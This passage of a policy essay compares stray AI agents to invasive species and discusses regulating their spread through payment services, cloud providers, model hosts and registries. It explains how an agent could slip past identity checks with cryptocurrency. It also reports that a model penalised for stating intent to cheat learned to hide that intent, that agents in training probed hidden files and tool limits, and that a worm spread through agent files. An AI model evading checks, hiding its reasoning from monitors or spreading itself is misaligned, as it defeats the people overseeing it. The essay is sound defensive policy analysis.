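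*Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) compares three 13-year periods. Observers found 19 new invaders before any rule, 26 under the rule with the exemption, and 4 after the rule covered every ship. Changes in water temperature, shipping traffic and search effort didn't explain the drop. Some recent arrivals may still be too scarce to detect, so the count of 4 could rise, but it is very unlikely to reach 26.

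The package store in OpenAI's tests was something like an empty tank, and a rule that exempted computers described as offline would have missed it.

### Companies that carry agents

Several kinds of company can spread agents as ships spread invasive species, because agents or their parts pass through their systems unexamined. Computing providers rent out the machines, model hosts run the models that do the reasoning, registries distribute packages and skills, and payment services move the money.

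Payment services have the oldest duties. Anti-money-laundering laws in most countries require banks and regulated cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers. But a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank, and the identity check usually happens only when someone converts the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An agent can therefore avoid the check by earning cryptocurrency and using it to pay a server company.

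Governments have tried to give computing providers similar duties. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained certain large models. It hadn't finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's threshold was too high to cover a stray agent running on a small published model, which needs only one processor.

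Model hosts can refuse any customer, and some already vet those who want sensitive abilities. One host's refusal does little if the agent can move to another, so hosts would need a way to warn each other. Registries voluntarily scan packages for malware. A stricter registry could verify its publishers' identities, check every update as carefully as the first version, and hold updates back for a few days, much as governments quarantine imported plants. When an update fixes a security flaw, this delay would leave users exposed for longer.

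Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems carry identifiers, so that the companies and people they deal with could find out who is responsible for them. The AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a server. A stray agent would be unlikely to identify itself voluntarily, so identifiers would be useful only if they were hard to forge and carriers turned away agents without them, as ports can turn away ships that lack a ballast certificate.

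| Duty | On whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights against theft | Developers of models with systemic risk | Law in the EU |
| Report serious incidents | Large developers | Law in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Isolate and monitor tests | Developers | Voluntary |
| Hire outside auditors | Six American companies | Voluntary commitment |
| Allow independent investigations | Developers | Proposed |
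| Identify customers | Payment services | Law in most countries |
| Identify customers | Computing providers | Proposed in the United States |
| Be able to shut down customers' machines | Computing providers | Proposed, and vetoed in California |
| Scan packages and skills | Registries | Voluntary |
| Require agents to carry identifiers | Hosts and other carriers | Proposed |

Model developers now have some legal duties, but the companies whose systems an agent would have to pass through have few duties written with agents in mind.

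### A responsible party for each pathway

Hulme and colleagues wanted each pathway to have one party who answers for it. Most of their list carries over.

| Pathway | Responsible party for species | Counterpart for AI agents | What they could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Applicant | Whoever launches an agent to run with no operator | Obtain permission first, or not launch it |
| Escape | Importer | Whoever runs the agent, whether a laboratory or a person at home | Contain it, watch it and be able to stop it |
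| Contaminant | Exporter | Whoever publishes the package or skill | Sign it and check what is in it |
| Stowaway | Carrier | The registry, host or computing provider | Apply the same checks to everything that passes through |
| Corridor | Developer of the canal or other link | The company that connects two agent platforms | Assess the link beforehand and be able to close it |

In the last row, "developer" means whoever digs the canal, so a company that trains a model is responsible for a corridor only if it also builds the connection. For unaided spread, responsibility would fall on whoever launched or lost the first agent, if they can be identified.

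The exporter is the weak point. A nursery that ships maples can be traced and wants repeat business, but someone who uploads a malicious skill can use a new name every time, so in practice the registry has to do the exporter's checking as well as its own. Importers also differ in their ability to meet their duties. OpenAI can afford a team that responds to alerts at night, but someone using an agent to book a gym class can't, so the makers of agent programs would have to build in an off switch and sensible defaults for that user.

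The table omits publishers of model weights, who most resemble nurseries. Hulme and colleagues would presumably regulate nurseries through the importer, since garden plants count as escapes. But the importer of a new garden plant is usually a business that sells it on, whereas each downloader of a model is in effect an importer. Making each downloader responsible for their own agents is fair, but it leaves nobody responsible for all the agents together.

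### Checking agents without counting them

Nobody can count the uncontrolled agents in a sample of a data centre's traffic the way an inspector can roughly count the organisms in a cubic metre of water. An uncontrolled agent may run the same program and model as a legitimate one. The difference is whether an accountable person could stop it, which doesn't show up in the traffic.

But the rule that worked in the Great Lakes required the water in ships' ballast tanks to be as salty as the ocean, which an inspector can test in a minute with a cheap instrument, without counting organisms. Regulators could look for something equally easy to check in computing. For agents made of text files, one candidate is whether the software discards changes to those files after each session. AgentWorm failed in every trial when OpenClaw's sandboxing did this, even though the sandbox didn't have to detect the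 worm. However, the agent also loses information its owner wanted it to keep.

For computing providers, the equivalent might be whether a person is responsible for each machine. A provider could ask customers every few months to confirm that someone is still in charge of any machine running unattended, and suspend the machine if no one replies. This would find agents whose engineer lost interest or whose owner died. It would work less well against an agent that can answer the request itself, so the confirmation would have to require something an agent can't easily fake, such as a bank's identity check.

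Checks like these inconvenience everyone in order to catch a few. A student who rents one processor for a weekend looks much like a stray agent running on Qwen3.6-27B. If the rule starts at one processor, it affects every such student, and people with good reasons for privacy, such as dissidents, may have to stop renting. If it starts at a hundred, it would still cover groups of the size that grow in Crawley and Tanaka's model, unless they split across a hundred accounts. A graduated rule, with a light check for everyone and a serious one for large fleets of unattended machines, seems the most defensible, but it would catch lone agents only by luck.

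### What an imperfect check leaves behind

Suppose there are 1,000 stray agents, 10 of which are good at hiding, and a monthly check removes 90% of the ordinary ones and 10% of the hiders. After three months, about one ordinary agent and seven hiders remain. The checks are worthwhile, since they have removed more than 99% of the agents. But hiders have gone from 1% of the population to 88%, so the next check will remove only about a fifth of the remaining agents, and later ones only about a tenth. If the survivors copy themselves, their copies inherit whatever made them hard to find.

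This can't happen among exact copies of one agent until some change their files, but it may happen earlier, in training. OpenAI found that during one training run behind the July model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training reinforced this. Careless use of a monitor can make matters worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it meant to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing down its intent. They recommended against strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning then stops being useful as a warning.

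The practical lesson is to use several different checks and keep some of them out of training. An agent that has learned to get past one check must then still get past another it has never encountered. Ships similarly combine filters with ultraviolet light or chemicals to treat ballast water.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can "become a lineage". Their proposed assessment looks for the five properties described earlier, from creating new instances to reaching the outside world. They would then tie deployment decisions to fixed conditions. An agent could not rent cloud machines by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in a sandbox, an independent party would log its riskier actions, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. The developer would also have to show that the agent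 still accepts shutdown in situations unlike its training.

These conditions are useful because they work for both containment and vector rules. Before an agent leaves a developer's systems, the developer can test whether it can be shut down, and a cloud company can refuse to host an agent without a valid signature. The conditions also apply whether or not anyone meant the agent to spread, so the cloud company would apply the same test to released and escaped agents.

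The assessment is less measurable than Rana and Singh suggest. An ordinary OpenClaw agent keeps memories, rewrites its own files and uses the internet, and its owner will keep it if it is useful and delete it otherwise. If it can also start a second copy, it has all five properties. Yet hardly any OpenClaw agents are about to start a lineage, so a regulator would need a threshold for each property.

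Crawley and Tanaka's population model offers one way to quantify this. A laboratory could let agent groups of different sizes try to grow in a closed network, and record whether they gain members faster than a realistic defence removes them. If they do, the system is over the threshold. The result would depend heavily on the defence, so the same agent might pass in a test that imitates a bank's network and fail in one that imitates household devices. This dependence is awkward for a legal standard, but an agent's chances outside the laboratory also depend on the defences it meets.

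### Agents that meet no checkpoint

Containment rules become much less effective once a model is public. The European Union's directive doesn't apply to microbes that are already on the market with the proper consent, because there is no point in guarding a laboratory's copy of something anyone can buy. Guarding one copy of published weights would be equally pointless. A government could still require people to contain the agents they build from those weights, but it would have no list of premises to inspect.

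Carriers can't fill the whole gap, because anyone with a good enough computer can run an agent on downloaded weights without a computing provider or model host. Guan and colleagues' worm, which did its reasoning on machines it had captured, showed that an agent may not need a willing provider either. Ordinary computer security rules apply to those machines, but they bind the owners only loosely, and many people who own a device such as a smart oven don't know that it has software to update.

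An agent on a private machine still has to use other people's systems to earn money or spread. It needs accounts, payments, customers and somewhere to host its copies. Carriers can act at those points, whichever pathway the agent took and however careful its keeper was. An agent that needs none of these, because its owner pays for the electricity and it never contacts anyone, would be very hard to find but would also do very little.
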